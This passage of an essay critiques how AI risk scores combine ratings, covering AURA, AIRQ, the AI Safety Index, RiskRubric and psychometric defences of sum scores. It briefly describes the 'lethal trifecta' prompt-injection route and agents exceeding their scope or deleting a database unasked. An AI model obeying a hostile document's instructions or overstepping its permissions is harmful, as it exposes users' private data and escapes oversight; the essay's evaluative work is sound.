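A sum can approximate a product well when the systems are similar. Suppose the office compares the claims agent with a new version whose probability of failure, severity and share of unstopped harm are all 10% higher. Adding the three increases gives a 30% rise in expected loss, while multiplying the factors gives 1.1³ = 1.331, a rise of 33.1%. For most decisions this difference is too small to matter. If all three figures doubled, adding would give a rise of 300%, but the actual rise would be 700%.

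The weights in such an approximation are valid only for systems close to the one the office worked them out for. Raising the probability of failure by one percentage point costs £1,800 a year for the claims agent and £200,000 for the plant software. An office that handles only claims agents could use one set of weights for years, but an office that also runs a chemical plant would need more than one set.

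A sum can rank the systems exactly by expected loss if every step on a given scale multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, because adding the logarithms of several quantities gives the logarithm of their product. The weights must then reflect the size of those factors. In the invented estimates, the four steps from the lowest to the highest level of harm multiply the loss by 100,000. The three steps from 2 to 5 multiply it by about 33 for autonomy and by 5 for governance. A step of harm should therefore count about two and a half times as much as a step of autonomy and about five times as much as a step of governance. Equal weights would be right only if a step multiplied the loss by the same factor on every scale. The method also fails if any of the quantities can be zero, because zero has no logarithm.

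Adding is also correct when the parts are separate losses measured in the same unit. If a claims agent is likely to cost £10,000 a year in wrong payments and £8,000 in leaked data, the total is £18,000 a year. Harm, autonomy and governance jointly determine a single loss, so this case does not cover them.

### AURA and the choice of weights

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a way to score an AI agent's actions before it takes them. A language model, with human help where it is uncertain, rates each action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. It gives a separate rating for each context where the dimension applies, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. The score is the weighted average of these ratings, multiplied by 100. Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, must take precautions if it is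 between 30 and 60, and must ask a human if it is higher.

Satta Chiris and Mishra define a weight as the "relative importance" of a dimension or context, the idea Morton warns against. They let users weight all dimensions equally or weight each in proportion to the number of contexts in which it applies. They also suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to a field, and 10% to those specific to the action.

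The choice of weights can decide whether a human sees the action. Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer database. Reversibility gets the maximum rating of 1 in the one context where it applies. Privacy gets 0.1 in four contexts, and fairness gets 0.1 in five. With equal weights, the score is 100 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 40, so the agent has to take precautions. Weighting each dimension by its number of contexts gives 100 × (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 19, and the agent deletes the database without asking. The second score is lower because reversibility applies in only one context, but how often a dimension applies is a poor guide to how much damage it can involve.

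The 50/40/10 split has a similar effect. If the risks specific to an action get the maximum rating and everything else gets 0.2, the score is 28, which is low enough for automatic approval. If everything else gets 0, the score is only 10. These risks are sometimes the main reason to stop an action, but under this split they can never prevent automatic approval on their own.

In Satta Chiris and Mishra's worked example, an agent tries to sign a user up on an untrusted website. The action scores 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, just below the 0.60 at which a sample rule would block it. Consent has the highest rating of the five dimensions, at 0.80. If the five dimensions started with equal weights, doubling the weight of consent would raise the score to 0.62, and the rule would block the sign-up.

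AURA partly protects against compensation. It also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low but a few ratings dominate. For the database, this measure would be 54 out of 100 with weights by frequency, which ought to attract attention. But they don't specify how high it must be to require a review, and the sample thresholds use only the average. Users can also write rules that override the score, such as one that sends every irreversible deletion to a human.

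Satta Chiris and Mishra justify the weighted sum partly by noting that it is monotonic, meaning that a higher rating never lowers the score. That is a sensible requirement, but multiplying the ratings would also satisfy it, so it doesn't establish that the dimensions contribute separately. Some of them plainly interact. For example, irreversibility matters little when nothing of value is lost, as when an empty test database is deleted.

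### AIRQ and the value of a dangerous agent

The security vendor Adversa AI leads the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), the scheme behind the ratings of 100 agents. Weighted sums supply two of the three inputs to its final formula, which is not itself a sum.

| Input | Range | What it covers | How the ratings combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface (A) | 1 to 10 | How easily an attacker can compromise the agent | Ten factors with weights from 7% to 15% |
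| Blast radius (B) | 1 to 10 | How much damage a compromised agent can do | Six factors with weights of 15% or 20% |
| Defence controls (D) | 0 to 15 | How well the agent is protected | Plain sum of five ratings from 0 to 3 |

Adversa AI says that it calibrated the weights to current threat data and that they "encode an editorial judgment about which factors matter most". The plain sum for defences allows compensation, so a full audit trail can make up for a complete lack of isolation. Neelou and colleagues found that 37% of the agents had good logging but poor defences for preventing or limiting harm. They regard such logs as useful for investigating an attack afterwards, not for stopping it.

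The designers noticed that a weighted sum for the attack surface can miss a dangerous combination. If an agent reads content from strangers, has access to private data and can send data out, a hostile document can simply instruct it to send out that data. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The designers give any agent with all three capabilities an attack surface of at least 4.8, however low its weighted sum is. This floor is a sensible way to handle an interaction that a sum cannot express, but its value has a weaker basis. It was 6.0 until the designers changed the scale and multiplied it by 4/5. They also count an attack surface as large only from 5 up, so an agent at the floor does not count as having a large one.

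The three inputs produce the final score as follows:

AIRQ = B × (A·D/7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

If the defence score D is 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate, A·D/7 equals A. The fraction is then (A + 5) ÷ (A + 5) = 1, so the score equals the blast radius. An agent that can do more damage therefore gets a higher score, which the scheme treats as safer. Scores of 6 or more mean "Minimal Risk", and scores below 3 mean "Critical Risk". Four invented agents illustrate this.

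| Agent | A | B | D | AIRQ score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little access, adequate defence | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2.00 | Critical |
| Little access, the best possible defence | 2 | 2 | 15 | 2.65 | Critical |
| Wide access, adequate defence | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.00 | Minimal |
| Maximum exposure and damage, no defence | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | High |

The first agent is in the Critical band, although Adversa AI's own bands rate its attack surface, blast radius and defences each as "Low Risk". It would stay in the Critical band even with perfect defences. The last agent, which anyone can break into and which can then do the most damage, scores better than either of the harmless ones.

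Adversa AI uses the score to express "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. It intends the score to reward powerful agents with good defences and penalise limited agents, even well-protected ones. Neelou and colleagues add that the score rates the balance of power and protection, and that it can conflict with the quadrant, a separate classification by attack surface and defences. The first two agents in the table are in the Tight Operators quadrant, which the report describes as the lowest-risk profile and recommends as a starting point for new deployments.

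The formula makes more sense with this explanation, because a company that needs an agent with wide powers may want to know which powerful agents have decent protection, and the blast radius roughly indicates what an agent can do. But a low score then means that an agent has either limited capability or poor protection, so "Critical Risk" is the wrong name for an agent that scores low only because it is limited.

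The formula lets defences change the effect of the attack surface, which a sum could not do. In the loss model, good controls can reduce the danger from an extra way into the system, but the extra way in never makes the system safer. In AIRQ, however, a larger attack surface improves the score once D is above 7. For example, an agent with B = 6, D = 9 and a weighted attack surface of 3 scores 6.64. If it is then found to have all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta, the floor raises its attack surface to 4.8 and its score rises to 6.84.

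## Averaging grades into a company or model scorecard

Some scorecards use experts instead of a formula like AIRQ's to weigh factors against one another and assign a letter grade. Someone then turns the letters into numbers and averages them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) works this way. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it has a whistleblowing policy. The grades are for safety practices, so a higher score is better.

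### From letters to a total

Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, received the same file of evidence and gave each company letter grades by domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converts the letters with the US grade-point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

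Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators, like Existential Safety, or ten, like Information Sharing. Within a domain, the reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. An individual grade also affects the total more in a domain that fewer reviewers graded.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Score |
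|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
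| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The letters appear to be averages rounded down. xAI's overall grade is an F, although its average of 0.65 is much closer to 0.7 than to 0. The domain letters follow the same pattern. If they were rounded to the nearest grade, the scores behind Z.ai's six letters could average at most 0.82, which is less than its published 0.88.

### What the letters settle

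Dominance shows which parts of the ranking would hold even if each domain had its own numbering. The nine companies form 36 pairs. In 30 of them, the company with the higher score dominates the other, meaning its letter is at least as good in every domain. Anthropic dominates all eight others, OpenAI dominates the seven below it, and Google DeepMind dominates the six below it. All eight other companies dominate Mistral, so the institute's finding that Mistral came last does not depend on the numbers assigned to the letters.

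With six scales of thirteen levels and random, independent grades, dominance would leave about 95% of pairs open. Here it leaves only five pairs open, or 14%, because companies that do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. A sixth pair, Alibaba and Z.ai, goes against the published ranking.

In each of the five open pairs, one company has the higher grade in Current Harms and the other has the higher grade in at least one other domain. The next table gives the Current Harms weight at which each pair would change places if the other five domains each kept a weight of 1. The calculation uses the published letter grades because the institute does not publish the domain averages.

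| Higher score | Lower score | Order reverses if the weight of Current Harms is |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Z.ai | above 3.9 |
| Meta | Alibaba | above 3.2 |
| xAI | DeepSeek | above 2.9 |
| Z.ai | xAI | below 0.59 |
| Alibaba | xAI | below 0.18 |

Most of these weights are far from 1, so only someone with a very different view of Current Harms would reorder the companies. The order of Z.ai and xAI is the easiest to change. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military use, while most of the other domains cover what a company does or publishes to prevent harm. A reader who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real harm could reasonably halve the weight of Current Harms, which would put xAI ahead of Z.ai.

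If all six domains must share one numbering, the order of these five pairs is also fixed. Sorted from best to worst, Meta's letters are C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F and Z.ai's are C-, D, D-, F, F, F. Meta's grade is at least as high in every position, and the same comparison confirms the published order in the other four pairs. With equal weights, the numerals chosen for A to F do not affect the ranking at this last step. The order of the five pairs does depend on treating a C- in one domain as equal to a C- in another.

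Rounding to letter grades hides some disagreement between domains. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there, so Anthropic's unrounded averages don't dominate OpenAI's. But two averages that both round down to C+ are less than 0.4 apart, while Anthropic's B in Governance puts it more than 0.7 ahead of OpenAI's C. Only lopsided weights would therefore rank OpenAI above Anthropic overall.

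### Why Alibaba scores below Z.ai

Alibaba has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in Governance, D- against F. No numbering of the published letters that keeps their order could put Z.ai ahead. Z.ai can still have the higher total because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and not the letters. These invented domain scores fit both companies' letters and totals:

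| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.55 | 0.40 | F, F |
| Current Harms | 1.85 | 1.80 | C-, C- |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.85 | 0.80 | D-, D- |
| Existential Safety | 0.45 | 0.30 | F, F |
| Governance | 0.50 | 0.80 | F, D- |
| Information Sharing | 1.10 | 1.10 | D, D |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | |

Z.ai's small leads in four domains add up to more than Alibaba's lead in Governance, but rounding hides them. F hides the most, because it covers every average from 0 to just below 0.7, while most other letters cover a range of 0.3 or 0.4. Of the 54 domain letters in the scorecard, 18 are Fs.

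So the published order may be correct, since the unrounded averages contain information that the letters lack. Readers can't check it from the letters, but printing the domain averages to two decimals would let them.

A lead of 0.01 is too small to mean much in any case. If five reviewers graded a domain and one raised Alibaba's grade from F to D-, Alibaba's total would rise by 0.7 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.023, enough to overtake Z.ai.

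### The step from F to D-

In the grade-point system, moving from F to D- adds 0.7 points, more than the two steps from D- to D+ combined. The larger jump may make sense in a school, where an F earns no credit for the course. But a company that moves from F to D- on whistleblowing has not necessarily improved more than one that moves from D- to D+.

The size of this step can affect the domain letters, which are already averages. Suppose four reviewers grade two invented companies. The first company gets four D- grades, and the second gets two D+ grades and two Fs. The averages are 0.70 and 0.65, so the first company receives a D- and the second an F. If an F were worth 0.4, which is 0.3 below a D-, the second company would average 0.85 and score higher than the first.

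The dominance test therefore covers only half of the averaging. It shows that the order of most companies holds given their domain letters, but those letters might change if the individual grades behind them were assigned different numbers. Checking this would require the individual grades, which the Future of Life Institute keeps confidential.

### Reviewers with different standards

A strict reviewer who marks every company down by the same amount lowers the scores without changing the ranking. Differences in standards matter more when they affect only some companies. In Governance, the reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A reviewer who counts missing evidence as failure lowers the scores of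 only the secretive companies.

Reviewers who use more of the scale also have more influence on the average. Suppose one reviewer gives company P a C and company Q a C-, and another gives P a C- and Q a B. Q averages 2.35 and P averages 1.85. The averages are the same whether the second reviewer saw a much bigger difference between the companies or just gives high and low grades more freely.

Comparisons between domains are even less reliable, because the domains may have had different reviewers. The institute's finding that Existential Safety is the weakest domain could partly reflect stricter graders. But the written comments make it more likely that the weakness is real. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, and that criticism does not depend on how anyone converts a D+ into a number.

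The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. But choosing their own weights lets reviewers account for how indicators interact, which fixed weights do not. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Comparing two editions

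Anthropic scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 2.66 in July 2026. Its score barely changed even though all six of its domain letter grades did. Four went up, including Governance from B- to B, and two went down, including Risk Assessment from B to C+.

The index had also changed. The July edition added two indicators to Current Harms, one for major safety incidents and one for military use. Six of the eight December reviewers returned, and one new reviewer joined. A change of reviewers can move a company's score even if the company does nothing. Suppose every reviewer graded every domain. If the six who stayed gave a company an average of 1.0 both times, the two who left had given it 1.7, and the new reviewer gave it 0.7, its total would fall from 1.18 to 0.96. That is nearly as large as Z.ai's actual drop from 1.12 to 0.88.

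Something similar may have happened in Governance, where Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each fell two letter steps. Governance may have worsened at all four companies within seven months, but grading missing evidence more harshly could produce the same pattern. The institute could help readers tell the difference by publishing averages for the six returning reviewers alone, without revealing individual grades.

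Ranks can be even more misleading than scores. The institute highlights that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. In December, fourth and sixth place were only 0.07 points apart, and the companies just ahead of Meta then fell sharply. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth in July even with its old score.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and the company is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the July report. Alibaba's score fell by 0.11 points, but its grade stayed at D-.

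### Reading the grades without the total

A defender of the index can reply that nobody has to use the total. The institute asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so a company's grade does not depend on how well its rivals do. It also publishes a letter grade for each domain, a summary of the reviewers' reasons, and the evidence on each indicator. Someone deciding whether to work at one of these companies can read the whistleblowing evidence and ignore the Information Sharing domain.

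This is a good defence of the index as a reference work but a less convincing one of the headline numbers, because the institute leads with ranks and failing grades. The institute also wants the index to create "reputational pressure", and a company's rank probably creates more of it than a hundred pages of evidence.

The domain letters are also hard to audit without the individual grades. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks, publishes its individual scores. It gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of 780 company-criterion pairs, so a critic can dispute a single judgement and recalculate. Confidential grades may make reviewers franker about companies they have to deal with, but they prevent that kind of check.

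### RiskRubric: test results and judgements

The Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric also gives a final letter grade from A to F, but it grades AI models instead of companies and gets much of its evidence from automated tests. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes six "pillars", each with its own grade. They combine into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the weights for the original version and a revised one.

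| Pillar | What RiskRubric examines | Main kind of input | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Data sources, training disclosures, licence terms | Judgement of documents | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much answers vary when a test is repeated | Measurement | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Attempts to override the model's safeguards or make it run hostile code | Measured rate | 25% | 20% |
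| Privacy | Requests for personal data and leaks of training data | Measured rate, plus severity judgements | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | Measured rate, once someone defines "harmful" | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement | Judgement | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive Agency | Whether the system stays within its scope | Tests of behaviour | 0% | 16% |

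If 20 of 200 hostile prompts get past one model's safeguards and 10 get past another's, the first model failed twice as often on that test. These rates have a true zero and equal steps, so the comparison is meaningful, unlike "twice as transparent". A different set of prompts could produce different rates. Some tests also include ordinal judgements. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) explains that the privacy test tags leaked personal data by severity, and someone has to decide how many minor leaks equal a serious one.

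Measured inputs don't determine the weights either. *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports total scores from 47 to 94, with a median of 81. It suggests that companies could set a minimum score, such as 75, for buying or deploying a model. If the total is a plain weighted average, a model with no points for security and full marks elsewhere would have scored 75 under the old weights and would score 80 under the new ones.

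Such an extreme profile is unlikely, because the same analysis found that models with strong security nearly always also did better on safety. But it also found that stricter protections often made models less transparent, so high scores on one pillar can offset low scores on another in practice. The threshold matters because some companies automatically fast-track models that score above a set level.

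The revision can also change a model's status without any change in its behaviour. An invented model might score 60 for transparency, 90 for reliability, 90 for security, 85 for privacy, 70 for safety and 80 for reputation. The old weights give it the median score of 81. Under the new weights, the first five pillars contribute 66.8 points. If the model scores 50 on the remaining pillar, Excessive Agency, its total is 74.8, just below the suggested minimum.

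Reputation was worth replacing because, according to Catteddu, it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage even if its maker is respectable. The revised version also covers agents and MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data, and adjusts the weights for each type of service. The adjusted weights suit each type better, but an 80 for an agent may not mean the same as an 80 for a model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), the new scores combine attack success rates with impact and likelihood. Testers can count successful attacks, but estimating impact usually takes judgement.

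Several organisations will run the tests in the new version, which the Alliance planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. This again raises the problem of raters with different standards, since one organisation's attacks may be harder to resist than another's. Unlike the AI Safety Index, the new version gives outsiders a way to investigate disagreements, because each organisation must keep its raw test records for audit. Testers must also disclose when they score their own products. One tester, Tumeryk, helped to write the rules, as its chief executive co-authored the concept paper for the new version, according to *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026).

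Each score will come with a confidence index based on how many organisations contributed to it. Three testers who give a model 60, 75 and 90 would produce the same index as three who all give it 75, although the first group disagrees about whether the model meets the minimum. Publishing the range of their scores would show this disagreement.

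## The case for adding ratings anyway

Psychologists have added up people's answers to test questions for more than a century. The steps between "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" are no more obviously equal than the steps between levels of autonomy, so the case against summed risk ratings seems to apply to many questionnaires too. Yet some questionnaire totals predict how people will do in a course or a job. Defenders of adding ratings have explained how that can happen, and their explanations fit some AI risk ratings much better than others.

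### Football numbers and raffle tickets

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, is the best-known attack on Stevens's rules. Professor X sells shirt numbers to a university's football players. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low, so the professor asks a statistician to test the complaint. The statistician adds, squares and averages the numbers, although they only identify players, and says that the arithmetic works the same wherever the numbers came from.

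The method is sound. Suppose the numbers 1 to 99 are equally common in a large stock, so their average is 50 and their standard deviation is 28.6. For 100 freshmen, the standard error of the average is 2.86. If the freshmen average 35, that is more than five standard errors below 50. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a gap that large is below 4%. The freshmen can use this result to judge how the professor hands out numbers, but not who plays better football.

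An office can use its AI ratings in the same way. If it assigns cases to two assessors at random, and one averages 2.1 for autonomy while the other averages 3.4, it has reason to suspect that they read the levels differently. It would need more support to conclude that the claims agent is riskier than the plant software, because that is a claim about the systems rather than the assessors.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, separates the assumptions of statistical tests from Stevens's worry that the answer may depend on an arbitrary coding. Statistical tests rarely assume anything about scale types, so running one on ordinal numbers breaks no statistical rule. An office may therefore calculate whatever it likes, but some conclusions will not follow from the result. Williams also rejects the popular idea that adding many ordinal answers produces an interval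 scale. The totals may look more like a bell curve, but adding the answers provides no way to check that two differences are equal.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and deny that data have a fixed scale type. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and 126 won. One guest checked whether she had won, which treats 126 as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, with ticket 56, realised that he had come too early to win. All three uses of the numbers were valid because the guests knew how the tickets were numbered.

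This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban a calculation in advance. But Velleman and Wilkinson also tell analysts to check afterwards whether the data plausibly support the scale their conclusion requires. The guests knew that the numbering started at 1 and skipped nobody, but the office knows nothing comparable about the steps between its levels.

Velleman and Wilkinson also repeat the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating measurements with slightly unequal steps as mere ranks throws away a lot of information. A calculation with the office's three scales supports this. If every profile is equally common, the sums from the numerals 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement) with the sums from the doubling series. Replacing the doubling series with 1, 10, 11, 12, 13 still gives a correlation of 0.85. So the choice of numerals can decide the order of close pairs,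 but it has only a moderate effect on the overall pattern of scores in a large portfolio.

It is also possible to know more than the order of the levels without knowing that the steps are equal. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that dividing scales into ordinal and interval is too coarse, which makes the usual rules too restrictive. In the office's hardest pair, for example, if all three scales share one numbering, the plant software (5, 2, 2) outscores the claims agent (3, 3, 4) exactly when the step from 4 to 5 is more than twice the step from 2 to 3. Someone could be confident of that without knowing the size of any step.

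Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, also attacks Stevens's framework but doesn't support averaging ratings. Thomas thinks that Stevens imposed rules without justifying them and then excused people for breaking them, and that researchers should instead show that whatever they study has the properties their calculations need. Ordinal numbers have no intervals, so Thomas considers their average undefined. If we rank the members of two groups of five by weight, each group separately, both groups have an average rank of 3, even if one group is much heavier. Thomas also rejects Lord's argument, because its conclusions are about the numbers and not the players.

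### When a higher total means more of a hidden trait

Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, offer a defence that doesn't need equal steps. It comes from item response theory, which treats each answer on a test as evidence about a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as spatial ability. The defence has three conditions:

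- *One trait*: a single hidden trait explains why the answers go together.
- *Monotone items*: having more of the trait never makes a positive answer less likely.
- *Local independence*: among people with the same amount of the trait, one answer gives no information about another.

For yes/no items, these conditions guarantee *stochastic ordering*. If θ is the trait and S the total, then P(θ > t | S = s) never falls as s rises, for every level t. For example, people with a total of 8 are at least as likely as people with a total of 7 to be above any given level of the trait. This holds even if some items are better indicators of the trait than others.

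In an invented example, half of all companies are careless with AI and half are careful. An auditor asks three yes/no questions, each about a different bad practice. A careless company has each bad practice with probability 0.8, and a careful one with probability 0.3. The probability of having exactly two is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 for a careless company and 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 for a careful one. Among companies with exactly two, 0.384 ÷ (0.384 + 0.189) = 67% are careless.

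| Bad practices | Share of these companies that are careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 95% |

This is consistent with the proof that renumbering can reverse the order of any pair in which neither profile dominates. The guarantee compares everyone who has one total with everyone who has another, so it doesn't establish with certainty how two particular companies compare.

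The sum can mislead when the conditions fail. Suppose the second question repeats the first in different words. A company with only the practice that both questions ask about now scores 2, and a company with only the other practice scores 1. Both have a 43% chance of being careless, so the extra point means nothing. AI questionnaires can easily double-count like this, for example by asking about both autonomy and the use of tools without approval.

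### What more than two levels cost

With three or more levels per item, the guarantee fails for most models. Another invented audit, with two questions each scored 0, 1 or 2, shows why.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 90% score 0, 10% score 1 | 50% score 0, 50% score 1 |
| Second question | 50% score 0, 50% score 2 | 40% score 0, 60% score 2 |

Of the companies with a total of 1, 80% are careless, compared with 40% of those with a total of 2. This is because a total of 1 always comes from a 1 on the first question, which is strong evidence of carelessness, while a total of 2 always comes from a 2 on the second, which is weak evidence. The unequal steps have again made the totals misleading, even though all three conditions hold.

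Such cases seem to be unusual. Sijtsma and colleagues cite simulations by Andries van der Ark in which totals mostly put people in the right order, with small errors between neighbouring scores. They also cite a proof that a weaker guarantee holds in many models. If people are split at any total, the upper group has more of the trait. In the invented audit, 55% of companies with a total of 2 or more are careless, compared with 44% of the rest. If the three conditions hold, this guarantee is useful for severity bands, which also split systems at a threshold.

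In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2024) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it applies to what researchers do in practice. The distortion grows with fewer items and more levels, and a typical psychology study has about seven items per trait. By that standard, the office's three five-level scales and Lehigh University's six ten-level ones are poor candidates for adding, while OWASP's ten three-level factors look better. McNeish considers combining multiple traits the more serious problem, because the ordering then breaks down quickly. Few researchers check for any of this. In one review that McNeish cites, only 2% of 288 health psychology scales came with evidence that the scores meant what they should.

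Robert Mislevy also replied. Braun and Mislevy (2004), in *Intuitive Test Theory*, had compared everyday ideas about testing, including adding up item scores, to everyday physics, which is wrong but good enough for playing fetch with a dog. In his reply, Mislevy traced the appeal of adding scores to an intuition that people share with "apes, frogs, and guppies". He feared that sums used without justification would harm the applications that rely on them.

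In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024), Sijtsma and colleagues agreed that using a sum responsibly often requires first showing that an item response model fits the data. They admitted that such models usually fit poorly under serious testing, but thought that some totals are useful anyway. They also pointed out that equal weights are easy to explain to the people being scored, who would find statistically estimated weights arbitrary and unfair. The same advantage applies to AI, since a vendor can check a plain sum by hand.

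### Symptoms of a trait or parts of an index

A fourth requirement underlies the other three. In earlier work that Sijtsma and colleagues cite, Borsboom argued that a sum of answers measures an attribute only if the attribute is a common cause of those answers. Anxiety, for example, causes both poor sleep and constant worry. Items like these are called *reflective* because they reflect a trait that exists apart from them. In a *formative* measure, or index, the items make up the attribute instead. Income, education and occupation make up a person's social position, but no hidden social position causes all three.

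One way to tell whether items reflect a hidden trait or make up an index is to imagine changing a single item. A sleeping pill improves an anxious person's sleep but may not reduce the anxiety. If the office requires an agent to get approval before acting, however, the risk itself falls. It is also hard to think of a hidden riskiness that would give a system access to dangerous machinery, make it autonomous and leave it without an owner. Harm, autonomy and governance are therefore parts of an index, and stochastic ordering does not justify adding them.

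The data can also be evidence against a single trait, because items can't be negatively correlated under the three conditions. In the office's four systems, harm and autonomy have a correlation of −0.87, because the dangerous plant software is closely supervised and the harmless playlist agent is not. These systems are invented, so they prove nothing, but an organisation that finds the same pattern in its records can rule out a one-trait model.

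Some AI scores are closer to psychological tests. A governance checklist might cover whether a system has an owner, whether anyone reads its logs and whether staff have rehearsed an incident. A well-run organisation would tend to meet all of these conditions, so the number it meets may indicate how well it is run. The AI companies that the Future of Life Institute grades also tend to do well or badly in all areas. A general commitment to safety could explain this pattern, but so could company size or openness. Adding ratings seems easier to defend within governance than across governance, autonomy and harm.

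Researchers can also test an index. *The Sum Score Model* (Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues, 2025) explains how to specify and test equally weighted sums in structural equation modelling, a family of methods for studying how several variables are related. For a risk score, the most interesting variable to relate it to would be what happened after deployment.

### Equal weights against expert judgement

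A sum can predict outcomes even if it doesn't measure a trait. Dawes (1979) collected the evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Faculty members at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students in psychology. An equally weighted sum of each student's entrance exam score, college grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with those ratings. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could use only 23 students for that comparison.

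Dawes reports four more comparisons. The numbers are correlations with the actual outcome, and the regression weights were estimated on one set of cases and tested on another.

| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
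| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | |

Equal weights always did better than the average judge, and random weights never did worse, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because both rows on grades concern the same 90 students, and the judges there were graduate students, not experienced admissions officers.

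The weights matter so little because different weighted sums tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. A sum can also work well when the features interact. The experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse by multiplying its three features in pairs and adding the products, and the plain sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with that value. Three independent ratings from 1 to 5 would give the same correlation.

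Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant factors but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. These ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the doctors' codings did. This supports having assessors write and apply the rating levels, then combining their ratings arithmetically. A committee that refuses to add the ratings still has to combine them some other way, and may do it less consistently.

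Equal weights are also a sensible default when data are scarce. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per factor before trusting regression weights. For OWASP's ten factors, that would mean 150 to 200 scored agents with known outcomes.

### Dawes's conditions

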